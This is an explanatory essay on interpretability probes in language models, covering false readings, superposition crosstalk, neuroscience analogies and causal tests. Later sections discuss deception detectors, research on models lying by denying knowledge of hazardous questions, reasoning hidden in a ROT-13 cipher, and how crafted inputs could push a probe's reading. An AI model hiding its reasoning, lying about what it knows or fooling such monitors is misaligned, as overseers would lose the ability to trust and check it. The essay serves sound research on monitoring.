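To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for an "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

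This prompt describes spiders without using the word, so a "spider" reading is true if it means that the text refers to spiders, but false if it means that the text contains the word. In the first case, the model detects the reference partly by inference, much as a reader does.

A reading can also be true only of a word the model has not yet written. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 was given a first line of verse ending in "night". Before it had written any of the second line, a reading of its activations had "fight" among the top-ranked words, and the model then ended that line with "fight".

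Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, and then to answer in plain English. They gave it 50 questions that each take several steps. For example, to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, the model has to get from Sally Ride to California and then to Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly.

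For each question, Fang and Marks built a probe for one of the steps. To build the one for "Sally Ride", they recorded the activation at the end of the name in plain English and subtracted the activations for random words. The probe's reading on the enciphered reasoning peaked close to where the model wrote "Fnyyl Evqr", and there was no such peak for randomly chosen concepts. The contrast was greatest at about layer 20 of 80. Around layer 58, they could often read the English word the model was writing in cipher, without knowing the cipher or choosing a name beforehand.

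This text did contain the name, in disguised form. The experiment shows that a probe built on plain English can respond to a concept in a form that was not used to build the probe. This may be an easy case, because the model learned the cipher from English reasoning that Fang and Marks had converted, and its middle layers may have changed very little. A model that developed its own code during training might not keep English in its middle layers.

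An activation reading can be correct even when the reasoning step it detects is false. Fang and Marks's answer key gives New York as the birth state of Elizabeth Blackwell, the first woman to receive a medical degree in America, but she was born in Bristol, England. If the model inferred New York, a high "New York" reading accurately reflected its reasoning even though Blackwell wasn't born there.

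A model can also get an intermediate step right and the final answer wrong. *Before the Word* (2026) describes 2024 work by Biran and colleagues on questions with an unstated intermediate step. Models identified the intermediate person or thing in early layers but took the second step in later layers. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected the answers to up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. In such cases, a probe for the intermediate step could be more accurate than the model's own answer.

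### The same readings under two labels

How many of a probe's positive readings are correct depends on how the probe is labeled. Suppose a model processes 1,000 passages. Fifty mention aquariums, and another 50 don't mention them but require the model to use the concept because of an earlier instruction or an unstated step. The other 900 have nothing to do with aquariums. The probe flags 45, 40 and 9 passages in the three groups. If the label is "the passage mentions aquariums", 45 of the 94 positive readings are correct, but if it is "the model is using the concept of aquariums", 85 are.

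| Label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Positive readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The passage mentions aquariums" | 90% | 5.2% | 17 | 48% |
| "The model is processing something about aquariums" | 85% | 1.0% | 85 | 90% |

The 40 readings in the middle group are false alarms under one label and hits under the other. The second row assumes that the model also processes the topic whenever a passage mentions it. The label a developer needs depends on the purpose. A company that bans users for requesting cyberattacks needs to know what the user asked for. A careful model might check whether a harmless security question is an attack, and the company shouldn't ban the user for that. Someone investigating why a model refused the question would want to know about that check.

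The experiments above don't measure how large the middle group is in practice, because the researchers wrote the prompts to produce the effect. To find out, developers would have to label a sample of their own traffic both ways.

The broader label is risky because a developer can use it to defend almost any probe, answering each false alarm by saying that the model must have been considering the property. This resembles the disjunction problem, in which adding causes to a state's content makes every occurrence correct. The claim that "X is being considered" needs evidence other than the reading itself, or it can't be shown to be wrong. That evidence was the instruction in Lindsey's work, the deciphered text in Fang and Marks's, and the change in the answer in the spider experiment.

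### Noise and scrambled input

The broader label is least useful when the input is noise. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random pixels to a vision network called CLIP. An algorithm then learned a set of features from the resulting activations, without using any activations from real photographs.

To find out what these features stood for, Suresh and colleagues ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through the network and looked at the 16 that activated each feature most. For many features, these had closely related labels. Some features also passed a stricter test, in which adding the feature's direction made the network give the feature's label to every one of 32 unrelated photographs. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the network imposes meaning on input that has none.

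If a "dog" feature is active on random pixels, the reading "a dog is present" is false. There is also no evidence that a dog is being considered, since there is no instruction, no problem to solve and no later answer that depends on dogs. This is the clearest false reading in this group of experiments.

A feature that responds to noise may not produce many false alarms. If it is weakly active on noise and strongly active on dogs, a threshold between those levels would prevent them. The test with photographs measures what a feature responds to, not how strongly it responds to noise. The similarity of the 16 photographs is also weaker evidence than it seems. CLIP places similar images near one another, so the photographs furthest along an arbitrary direction may also resemble one another.

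Suresh and colleagues also scrambled real inputs, this time using features learned from ordinary images and text. Cutting photographs into small squares and shuffling them activated up to 38 more features on average. Shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 more in a small language model. Both increases were largest in the middle layers, and shuffling larger pieces had less effect.

Scrambling increases the number of active features even though it destroys content. Suresh and colleagues believe the extra features are the network's attempts to find meaning, but they could also come from the algorithm used to measure them. The algorithm learned to rebuild ordinary activations from a few directions, and it may need more directions to rebuild an unusual activation, whatever the network is doing. In that case the extra readings would be measurement errors rather than mistakes by the network.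 Counting active features can't distinguish these explanations.

Random pixels are rare in ordinary use, so they should add little to a probe's false-alarm rate. Badly scanned documents and corrupted files are more common, and developers could include some in their tests.

### Signals that precede invented facts

Language models sometimes invent facts, and some of the internal signals that precede this look like false readings. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Steering along these directions could make the model invent details about unknown names when it would otherwise have declined to answer, or refuse questions about names it knew.

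A "familiar name" reading can be correct and still lead the model to invent an answer. According to Lindsey, an earlier case study found that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to work separately from those that retrieve facts about it. If someone asks for a paper by a researcher whose name the model has often met but whose papers it can't recall, the model may make one up. There is some evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has done this. Labelling the reading "the model knows the answer" would be wrong in such a case, because the model only recognises the name. A developer who wants to predict inventions needs to detect whether the model knows the answer, and so has to test the probe on familiar names with obscure facts.

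Other inventions seem to start with an expectation. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about a little-known person, Elon Ganor. In the model's final layer, the dominant associations were with technology entrepreneurs and the name "Musk". A "Musk" reading there is false of the person in the prompt, but it correctly indicates the mistake the model is about to make. The reading is therefore useful as a warning, provided nobody takes it as a description of the prompt.

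*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that famous names do not generally crowd out obscure ones as they do in this example. In questions with two scientists as possible answers, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% in one GPT setting and from 34.2% to 17.4% in one Claude setting. Perhaps models know enough about famous scientists to rule them out. The results show that fame is a poor substitute for measuring a model's internal familiarity signal. Because the study measured fame by Wikipedia pages and their readership, it doesn't show how often that signal misleads a model.

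Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored how far each summary departed from its article. From the features active while Gemma read an article, before it had written anything, they could predict whether the score would be above or below the median with 73% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Features in the most predictive layer explained about 27% of the variation in the scores.

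The features could have been correctly detecting something that makes an article hard to summarise, so this doesn't show that they were active without their usual causes. Length is one candidate, because the prediction used each feature's highest value in the article, and a feature has more chances to reach a high value in a longer article.

Suppressing the ten most predictive features reduced the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the least faithful. This suggests the features contribute to unfaithfulness, but some improvement was likely anyway, because summaries selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when the model writes them again under slightly different conditions.

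### Imagined scenes in the human brain

Neuroscientists have a close equivalent of the aquarium experiment. They train a decoder, a probe for brain activity, on people looking at something, and then apply it to people only imagining it. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* lists several studies in which decoders trained only on perception also worked on imagery. This is evidence that perception and imagery produce overlapping patterns in the brain. Some of the studies found these patterns in early visual areas and others in higher ones, possibly because only some tasks require people to imagine fine detail.

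In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched short videos and later while they recalled them. Decoders trained only on the watching sessions translated brain activity into the numbers that a language model computes for a caption. A search procedure then looked for a description that matched those numbers. The descriptions identified the right video out of 100 (chance was 1%) about 50% of the time for watched videos and, in the best participants, nearly 40% of the time for recalled videos.

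When a decoder detects a dog that a person is only recalling, the detection is a false alarm if the label is "this person is seeing a dog" and a hit if the label is "this person's brain is representing a dog". Horikawa could support the broader label with evidence from outside the scanner data, because the participants were told to recall particular videos.

The design has the same complication as Lindsey's, because participants read a description of the video they were to recall. These brain scanners measure changes in blood flow, which lag behind the brain activity that causes them, so some of the signal during recall might have come from reading the description. Horikawa points out that the decoders had learned from videos, not text. They also did worse on the preparation period, when participants read the description, and were close to chance for most participants. Reading is therefore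 unlikely to explain the whole result. The check is not decisive, though, because the same lag could have moved some of the effect of reading from the preparation period into the recall period.

*MIRAGE* compares decoders that reconstruct images from brain activity and reports that their performance on seen images poorly predicted their performance on imagined ones. Some decoders worked well on both, while others failed on imagery. A researcher therefore can't infer from a decoder's hit rate on seen images how often it will respond to imagined ones, and has to measure that separately, whether the aim is to read imagery or to avoid mistaking it for sight.

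## Single channels and distributed patterns

A reading can also rise because the network represents something else along an overlapping direction. How much this matters depends partly on whether one unit (a single number in an activation) carries a message or many units share it. Physiologists studied the same question in nerves long before researchers began probing artificial neural networks.

### Labelled lines

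A labelled line is a nerve fibre, or a chain of neurons, whose activity always carries the same message, determined by its connections. The idea applies Müller's doctrine to a single fibre. *The Labeled Line Principle*, a textbook chapter, describes how to demonstrate one. An experimenter puts a fine wire into a nerve in someone's arm, finds the patch of skin where pressure makes one fibre fire, and then sends tiny electric shocks through the same wire. The person feels pressure on that patch although nothing is touching it.

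Labelled lines also produce false alarms when no experimenter intervenes. Rhodopsin, the light-absorbing pigment in the eye's rod cells, changes shape when light hits it, and occasionally does so spontaneously. In 1956 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the two events are indistinguishable. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) reports that electrical recordings later confirmed this. A later stage can reduce these false alarms by responding only to several events close together, but it will then miss some faint flashes. Raising a probe's threshold likewise reduces false alarms but increases misses.

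### Colour and the principle of univariance

Strict labelled lines are rare. Mollon (1977) points out in *Neurons and Neural Codes* that every sensory neuron responds to a range of stimuli, so a drop in its activity could mean a weaker stimulus or a slightly different one. In a distributed code, or population code, many cells carry a message jointly, and each cell also helps carry other messages.

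Colour vision is the best-known example. The eye has three types of cone cell, called L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Once a cone has absorbed a photon, no information about the photon's wavelength remains, which is known as the principle of univariance. The cone's output can only go up or down, so a change in wavelength can have the same effect on it as a change in intensity.

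With simplified numbers, suppose that L cones have a sensitivity of 0.8 to an orange light and 0.4 to a green one, and that M cones have the reverse:

| Light | Intensity | L-cone output | M-cone output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Orange | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Green | 20 | 8 | 16 |

An L-cone output of 8 could come from a dim orange light or a brighter green one. Comparing it with the M-cone output distinguishes the two lights, because the ratio of L to M is 2 for the orange light and 0.5 for the green at any intensity.

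Mollon describes a similar arrangement in the rabbit's retina. One class of cells responds to movement, and each cell prefers one of just three directions. Together, the cells can represent every direction of movement without ambiguity.

Comparing the outputs of the three types of cone still leaves some ambiguity in colour vision, since the whole spectrum is reduced to three numbers. External causes that produce the same three outputs look the same. For example, a screen can make yellow from red and green light because the mixture affects the cones in the same way as pure yellow light.

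### Stimulating one type of cone

No natural light can stimulate M cones alone, because every wavelength that affects them also affects L cones, S cones or both. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this overlap by aiming a laser at individual cones. They first identified the type of each of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of a person's retina. Their system tracked the eye's movements and delivered 100,000 tiny doses of light per second, adjusting the dose for each cone. A laser that ordinarily looks green could produce colours from orange to blue-green, depending on which cones received its light.

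When Fong and colleagues aimed a laser only at M cones, people saw a blue-green of "unprecedented saturation", which the team named "olo". Every subject had to dilute olo with white to match it with the purest natural light of a similar hue, which shows that olo lies outside the normal range of colours. In control trials, the laser doses landed two cones away from their targets, and the colour shifted back towards the laser's usual one.

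The stimulation was imprecise. The best fit to the colour matches suggests that the targeted cones captured only a third of the absorbed light and their neighbours the rest. The experiment was also small, with five subjects and 222 colour matches in total.

No natural light produces this pattern of cone activity, so comparing activity across cones could in principle reveal something unusual. The subjects, however, just saw a very saturated colour. A distributed code makes this check possible, but the system receiving the code may not perform it.

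Stimulating a single cone does not reliably produce a colour specific to that cone. In *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018) found that most L and M cones consistently gave a sensation of white, while a smaller group repeatedly gave a hue. These results fit the account in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* that the brain infers the stimulus most likely to have produced the activity across all three cone types.

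### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

Stimulation deeper in the visual system can bias a judgement. Area MT, or V5, of the monkey's visual cortex contains clusters of neurons that fire most for motion in a preferred direction. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, review experiments in which Salzman and colleagues showed monkeys moving dots. The monkeys reported the dots' overall direction with an eye movement. On a random half of the trials, a current of 10 microamps stimulated one cluster while the monkey watched.

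The monkeys reported the cluster's preferred direction more often on trials with stimulation, although they earned a reward only for being right about the dots. The stimulation shifted the curve relating their answers to the dots, for easy and hard displays alike. Steering a linear probe has a similar effect, adding the same amount to the score whatever the input contributes.

The effect depended on which neurons the current reached. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to be tuned to similar directions, so a weak current mostly activates neurons with similar tuning. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre removed the bias. Raising the current to 80 microamps also removed it and made the monkeys' judgements worse overall, perhaps because the current spread to neurons tuned to other directions.

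People can report what such stimulation feels like. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* (Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of three patients with electrodes in their brains. Stimulating the corresponding human area could repeatedly produce an illusion of motion.

### Concept cells

Some neurons respond to much more specific things than motion. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reports that the neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted such neurons in 1967, including ones for faces and hands. The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story about neurons for mothers and grandmothers that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students around 1969. In the story, a surgeon removes every neuron that responds to a patient's mother. Afterwards the patient remembers the meals she cooked and the dress she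 wore, but not who cooked them or wore it.

Real neurons come close to this. Gross reports good evidence of cells in the human hippocampus, often called concept cells, that respond very selectively to individual faces. In monkeys, however, even the most selective face cells usually respond weakly to other faces, so Gross suggests that a specialised group of cells may represent a particular face.

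Small tests can make a neuron seem more selective than it is. A neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures might also respond to around 100 of the 10,000 things the person can recognise. An observer who named the neuron after that one picture would misread most of its activity.

### Units and axes in artificial networks

Artificial networks also have units that appear to respond to one thing and units that respond to several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes Gurnee and colleagues' study of the Pythia language models. In the middle layers, single units detect features such as French text. In the early layers, units that respond to a particular compound word also respond to unrelated sequences of words. The summed activations of three units separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data.

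Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. This can result from the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along the axes of a plane, so each unit responds to one feature. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. But the directions are still perpendicular, so a probe along one doesn't detect the other.

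The residual stream has almost no natural axes. If we rotated every activation in it and made the matching change to the weights that read from it and write to it, the network would give the same outputs, though the rescaling steps in some models complicate this slightly. A "horse" direction that lies along one axis before the rotation can involve thousands of units afterwards. Whether the horse message counts as "localised" therefore depends as much on the choice of coordinates as on the network.

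Inside an MLP, the axes do matter, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Individual neurons in a brain matter in the same way, since each has its own threshold.

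Even when the axes matter, a unit can have more than one meaning. Shi and colleagues report that random starting weights can lead several features to share a unit even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. A convincing name for a unit is also weak evidence that the unit is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the examples that most activate a random direction share a recognisable pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained unit.

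### Crosstalk between features

Here, a feature is a property that has its own direction in activation space, whether or not an algorithm has found it. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

Let w_j be the direction of feature j, scaled to length 1, and let f_j be how strongly the feature is active. If the activation is the sum of the active features,

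h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

then a probe along the direction of feature i gives

w_i · h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (w_i · w_j)

The first term is the feature's own strength, because w_i · w_i = 1. The rest is crosstalk, in which every other feature contributes its strength times its overlap with w_i. Shi and colleagues add a further term for any part of the activation that the features don't account for.

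Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we take one as an axis, their overlap (the dot product of their unit vectors) is the other's component along that axis. The squares of a unit vector's components in m dimensions add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m. The overlap therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions.

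If k other features are active at strength 1, their variances add, and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √k/64. Here is how often crosstalk alone would push a reading above a threshold of 0.5:

| Other active features | Standard deviation of crosstalk | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.003% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 16% |

When 1,024 other features are active, a feature present at strength 1 crosses the threshold about 84% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of a positive reading is only about 5. With 64 others active, the ratio is more than 30,000. So a probe that is excellent on a simple text can be poor on one that activates many features at once.

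*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a more general formula. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the variance of the crosstalk is approximately the number of active features times their mean squared strength, divided by the width of the layer. Doubling the strength of the other active features therefore raises the variance as much as quadrupling their number.

Arranging the directions carefully instead of choosing them at random would hardly reduce the average overlap. A bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random directions.

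One related feature can interfere with a reading more than a thousand unrelated ones. If a "saddle" direction has an overlap of 0.3 with the "horse" direction, a saddle feature at strength 2 adds 0.6 to the horse reading, which is enough to cross the threshold by itself. An overlap of 0.3 would practically never arise by chance, since it is about 19 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

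Training doesn't place directions at random, though. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that small networks can learn overlapping directions for correlated features, so that each helps to reconstruct the other. An overlap between "saddle" and "horse" would help on most inputs, since saddles often accompany horses, but it would cause false readings of "horse" in a saddle shop. So a calculation that assumes random directions is a guide to crosstalk from unrelated features, but it probably underestimates crosstalk from related ones.

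### Which changes move a reading

A single-channel reading comes from one unit, while a typical distributed reading in this space gives each of the 4,096 units a weight of about 1/64, positive or negative. The same changes to an activation can affect the two differently:

| Change to the activation | Size of change in single-channel reading | Size of change in distributed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the single channel's unit | 1 | About 1/64 |
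| Add 1 to some other unit | 0 | About 1/64 |
| Push of length 1 in a random direction | About 1/64 | About 1/64 |
| Push of length 1 along the probe's direction | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are the same for both readings because a single channel is the case where the probe's direction lies along an axis. Spreading a message over many units protects it against changes to single units, such as the death of a cell, but not against every change of a given size.

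This protection is weaker in an artificial network, because a researcher can push an activation in any direction as easily as along a single unit's axis. A push of length 1 along a distributed probe's direction changes each unit by only about 1/64, but together these changes move the reading by 1. Someone who checked the units one at a time might notice nothing unusual.

An attacker may be able to create such a push through the input alone. For example, a text could weakly activate 1,024 features, each with an overlap of +1/64 with the probe's direction. If each feature has a strength of 0.1, together they add 1.6 to the reading. If the overlaps had random signs, the total would typically be only about 0.05.

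Toy networks show a similar effect. Shi and colleagues report that one network's vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed. In another experiment, successful attacks disappeared when the layer was wide enough for every feature to have a direction perpendicular to the others. They leave open how much of the vulnerability of large networks superposition explains.

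### What a linear probe discards

A linear probe has the same limitation as a single cone cell, because its output can only go up or down. It reduces a distributed pattern to one number, which discards the comparisons that could distinguish different causes.

The horse and saddle features, with their overlap of 0.3, show what gets lost:

| Active feature | Horse reading | Saddle reading |
|---|---|---|
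| Horse at strength 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Saddle at strength 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

The horse probe gives the same score in both cases, but the saddle reading differs. We can correct the horse reading by subtracting 0.3 times the saddle reading and dividing the result by 0.91 (1 − 0.3²). This gives 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The corrected score is a linear probe with a different direction, and training on pictures of saddles without horses would push a probe towards that direction. But a direction in 4,096 dimensions can be perpendicular to at most 4,095 independent others, so if a network has 100,000 features, no linear probe can cancel the crosstalk from all of them.

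A nonlinear method can do better if only a few features are active at a time. Shi and colleagues consider three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and overlaps of −0.5. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative readings with zero gives the right answer. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are active, so no method could distinguish these two cases.

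The advantage of nonlinear methods grows with the number of active features. In the theoretical settings that Shi and colleagues review, doubling this number roughly quadruples the width needed for one linear map to recover every feature. A method that searches for the few features that explain the activation needs only about twice the width, but it takes more computation.

Cross-checks also have a limit that no method can remove. They only work when an internal cause produces part of a pattern without the rest. If a researcher copies in a complete natural activation, all its parts fit together, so there is no mismatch to detect.

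### Whether deception has a single internal counterpart

The derivation of crosstalk assumes that each property has its own direction. This may be reasonable for horses, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for complex states such as deception. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes describing how a network computes, which involves learned features, from describing it in terms of intentional states, such as beliefs, intentions and strategic deception. The post argues that an intentional state may have no simple counterpart in a description of how the network computes.

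Some philosophical accounts of belief support this doubt. Thormann (2026), in *defining strategic deception*, describes interpretationism, the view that an agent has a belief if attributing it best explains or predicts what we observe about the agent. On this view, the belief need not be a single item inside the agent. One version counts a system's internal computations as observations, so an interpretationist could still treat probe readings as evidence.

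There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, because lying is a relation between what a model asserts and what it believes. Let a be +1 if the model affirms a claim and −1 if it denies it, and let b be +1 if the model believes the claim and −1 if it disbelieves it. The model lies when a and b differ. If the activation contains a and b along separate directions, but nothing about whether they match, a linear probe can only compute

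s = ua + vb + c

where u, v and c are constants. Leaving out c, the score is u − v or v − u for lies and u + v or −u − v for honest statements. Both pairs are symmetric around zero. If the four cases are equally common, the probe's AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 for any u and v. A linear probe can detect lies in general only if the network has computed something about the mismatch, or if lies happen to have some other mark.

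When what a model asserts is fixed, what it knows can be enough to distinguish a lie from an honest reply. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so only what the model knew could make a reply a lie.

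Al Zami and colleagues built one set of directions by having models play honest and deceptive characters. On these identical replies, the role-play directions, which mainly tracked wording, did no better on Llama than random directions could. A "knowledge" direction, which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions that nobody can, separated the lies from the honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in a fourth.

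These results suggest that detecting lies requires information about both assertion and knowledge, but on Llama, adding the two kinds of direction worked no better on average across five sets of lies than using the main role-play direction alone. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

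Different kinds of deception may also correspond to different activation patterns. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Gemma-2-9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. A standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best general alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each set, such as one trained on dishonesty under pressure, raised the mean to 0.797. This figure is probably too high because the probes were chosen using the test results. However, experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception helps even when the probe is chosen before testing.

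The same study contains evidence that different lies have something in common. Changing the subject and form of the facts in the training data explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the instruction to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to an intention to deceive rather than to particular content. But the large effect of the instruction's wording shows that different instructions do not all lead the probes to detect the same thing.

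*Rift* (2026) makes a stronger case for a single counterpart. It compares three small language models from different families. Their activations have different axes, so the study describes each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a shared set of 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B could then detect lies in Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The signal also carried over between languages. This is good evidence that lies about simple facts have something in common across models. But the comparison between models covers only 24 facts, and concealing a plan or denying knowledge may look different inside a network.

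The accuracy of linear probes alone cannot settle the disagreement. A probe may succeed by adding up several correlates of deception, none of which is deception itself. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that only a nonlinear method can recover. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, two rarely active features share a single dimension. The best linear method explains only half the variation in each feature, while a nonlinear one explains nearly all of it.

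Testing any of these methods requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such examples. Developers could build a detector without assuming that deception has a single internal counterpart, for instance by comparing a model's statements with separate readings of the information it encodes. They would still need reliably labeled examples to measure the detector's error rates.

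## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe with well-measured error rates may still read a number that has no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three whole numbers, i, j and k, using three internal units:

unit 1 = i + j

unit 2 = i + j + k

unit 3 = k

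output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3

If the inputs are 2, 5 and 1, the units are 7, 8 and 1, and the output is 8. A probe on unit 1 always recovers the sum of the first two inputs, because unit 1 is that sum. But unit 1 has a weight of zero in the output, so the output would still be 8 if we set unit 1 to 100.

The probe's results alone could suggest that the network first adds i and j and then adds k. Geiger and colleagues test hypotheses like this with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while copying in an internal value from a run on another. For the inputs 4, 5 and 6, unit 1 is 9. If we copy this 9 into the run on 2, 5 and 1, the output should be 9 + 1 = 10 if the hypothesis is right. The output stays at 8, so the hypothesis is wrong.

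Suppose a second network has the same units but output weights of 1, 0 and 1. It gives the same output as the first for every input, and a probe on unit 1 works equally well. But the interchange changes its output to 10. This single intervention distinguishes the two networks, which no amount of data about inputs, readings and outputs could do.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One step in this task is working out how the sentences' objects are related, for example "odd idea" and "idea". Probes could recover this relation at nearly every layer and token position tested, and subtracting their accuracy on a control task made no real difference. But interchanges had the predicted effect at only a few positions. A failed interchange is weaker evidence here than in the small network, because each interchange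 replaced the activation at a single position, and BERT may combine information from several.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property, and a test for each:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe succeeds on examples held out of its training.
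- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. The test is an "ablate" intervention, which makes probes for the property less certain and leaves other information alone. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can be wrong about the property. The test is a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true answer and again leaves other information alone. If the output improves, the activation was wrong.

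An ablation can be partial. If a probe gives a word a 95% chance of being a noun and a 5% chance of being a verb, its uncertainty is 0.29 bits. An intervention that changes these chances to 60% and 40% raises the uncertainty to 0.97 bits, which is enough for the test.

Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would move the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun". If the explanation is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If nothing changes, the mistake probably arises elsewhere. A more general "modify" intervention moves the probe's predictions towards any chosen answer. The researcher could use it to push a noun towards "verb" in a sentence that BERT gets right, and check whether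 BERT then makes the expected mistake.

These tests are idealised in three ways:

- **They refer to every plausible probe.** Nobody knows how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them and requires the intervention to affect every successful probe that the later layers could resemble. In practice researchers can train only some of these, and it is an open question which ones qualify.
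- **They assume that nothing else changes.** Suppose BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Removing the information that "man" is singular might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject. BERT would then do worse even if it had never used the first kind of information. Researchers can check probes for other properties and compare the result with random changes of the same size, but they can't check every property.
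- **They assume that there is no backup.** If another part of the network supplies the same information, the output may not change although the network was using what the researcher removed. A large intervention can also cause strange behaviour by pushing activations outside their usual range.

Harding points out that copying an activation from another sentence, which may seem to avoid the need for probes, assumes the network represented that sentence correctly.

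### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature, and leaves open whether all four are necessary:

1. **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
2. **Exploitability:** the system can use that information.
3. **Behaviour:** using it enables behaviour related to the feature that is robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.
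4. **Role:** the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. If a driver navigates by the map, it represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing the driver does is related to ink. If someone only uses the map to soak up spilled milk, it has an effect, but not one that depends on where the streets are.

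So an intervention has to change the behaviour the information is thought to support. If removing information about parts of speech only made a model worse at telling dogs from horses, that wouldn't show that the model uses this information to build sentences.

Unit 1 in the small network meets the first condition and fails the last two. It's less clear whether it meets the second. Yetman treats a simple probe's success as good evidence of exploitability, because a large network could learn any function that a simple probe can. But the small network can't use unit 1 unless someone changes its weights. A successful probe shows that a network could learn to use the information, which is weaker than showing that this network can use it now.

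Yetman leaves out Harding's third criterion. Harding includes it because errors explain failures, just as the correct use of information explains successes, and explaining failures is one of the main reasons to study these models. Yetman replies that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A driver with a perfect map who lines up the compass the wrong way round will keep getting lost. Another driver, whose map is right only about the highways, will do fine by staying on them.

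I don't think the first example undermines the criterion's usefulness, because Harding's test involves changing the state and observing the result, rather than inferring an error from the failure.

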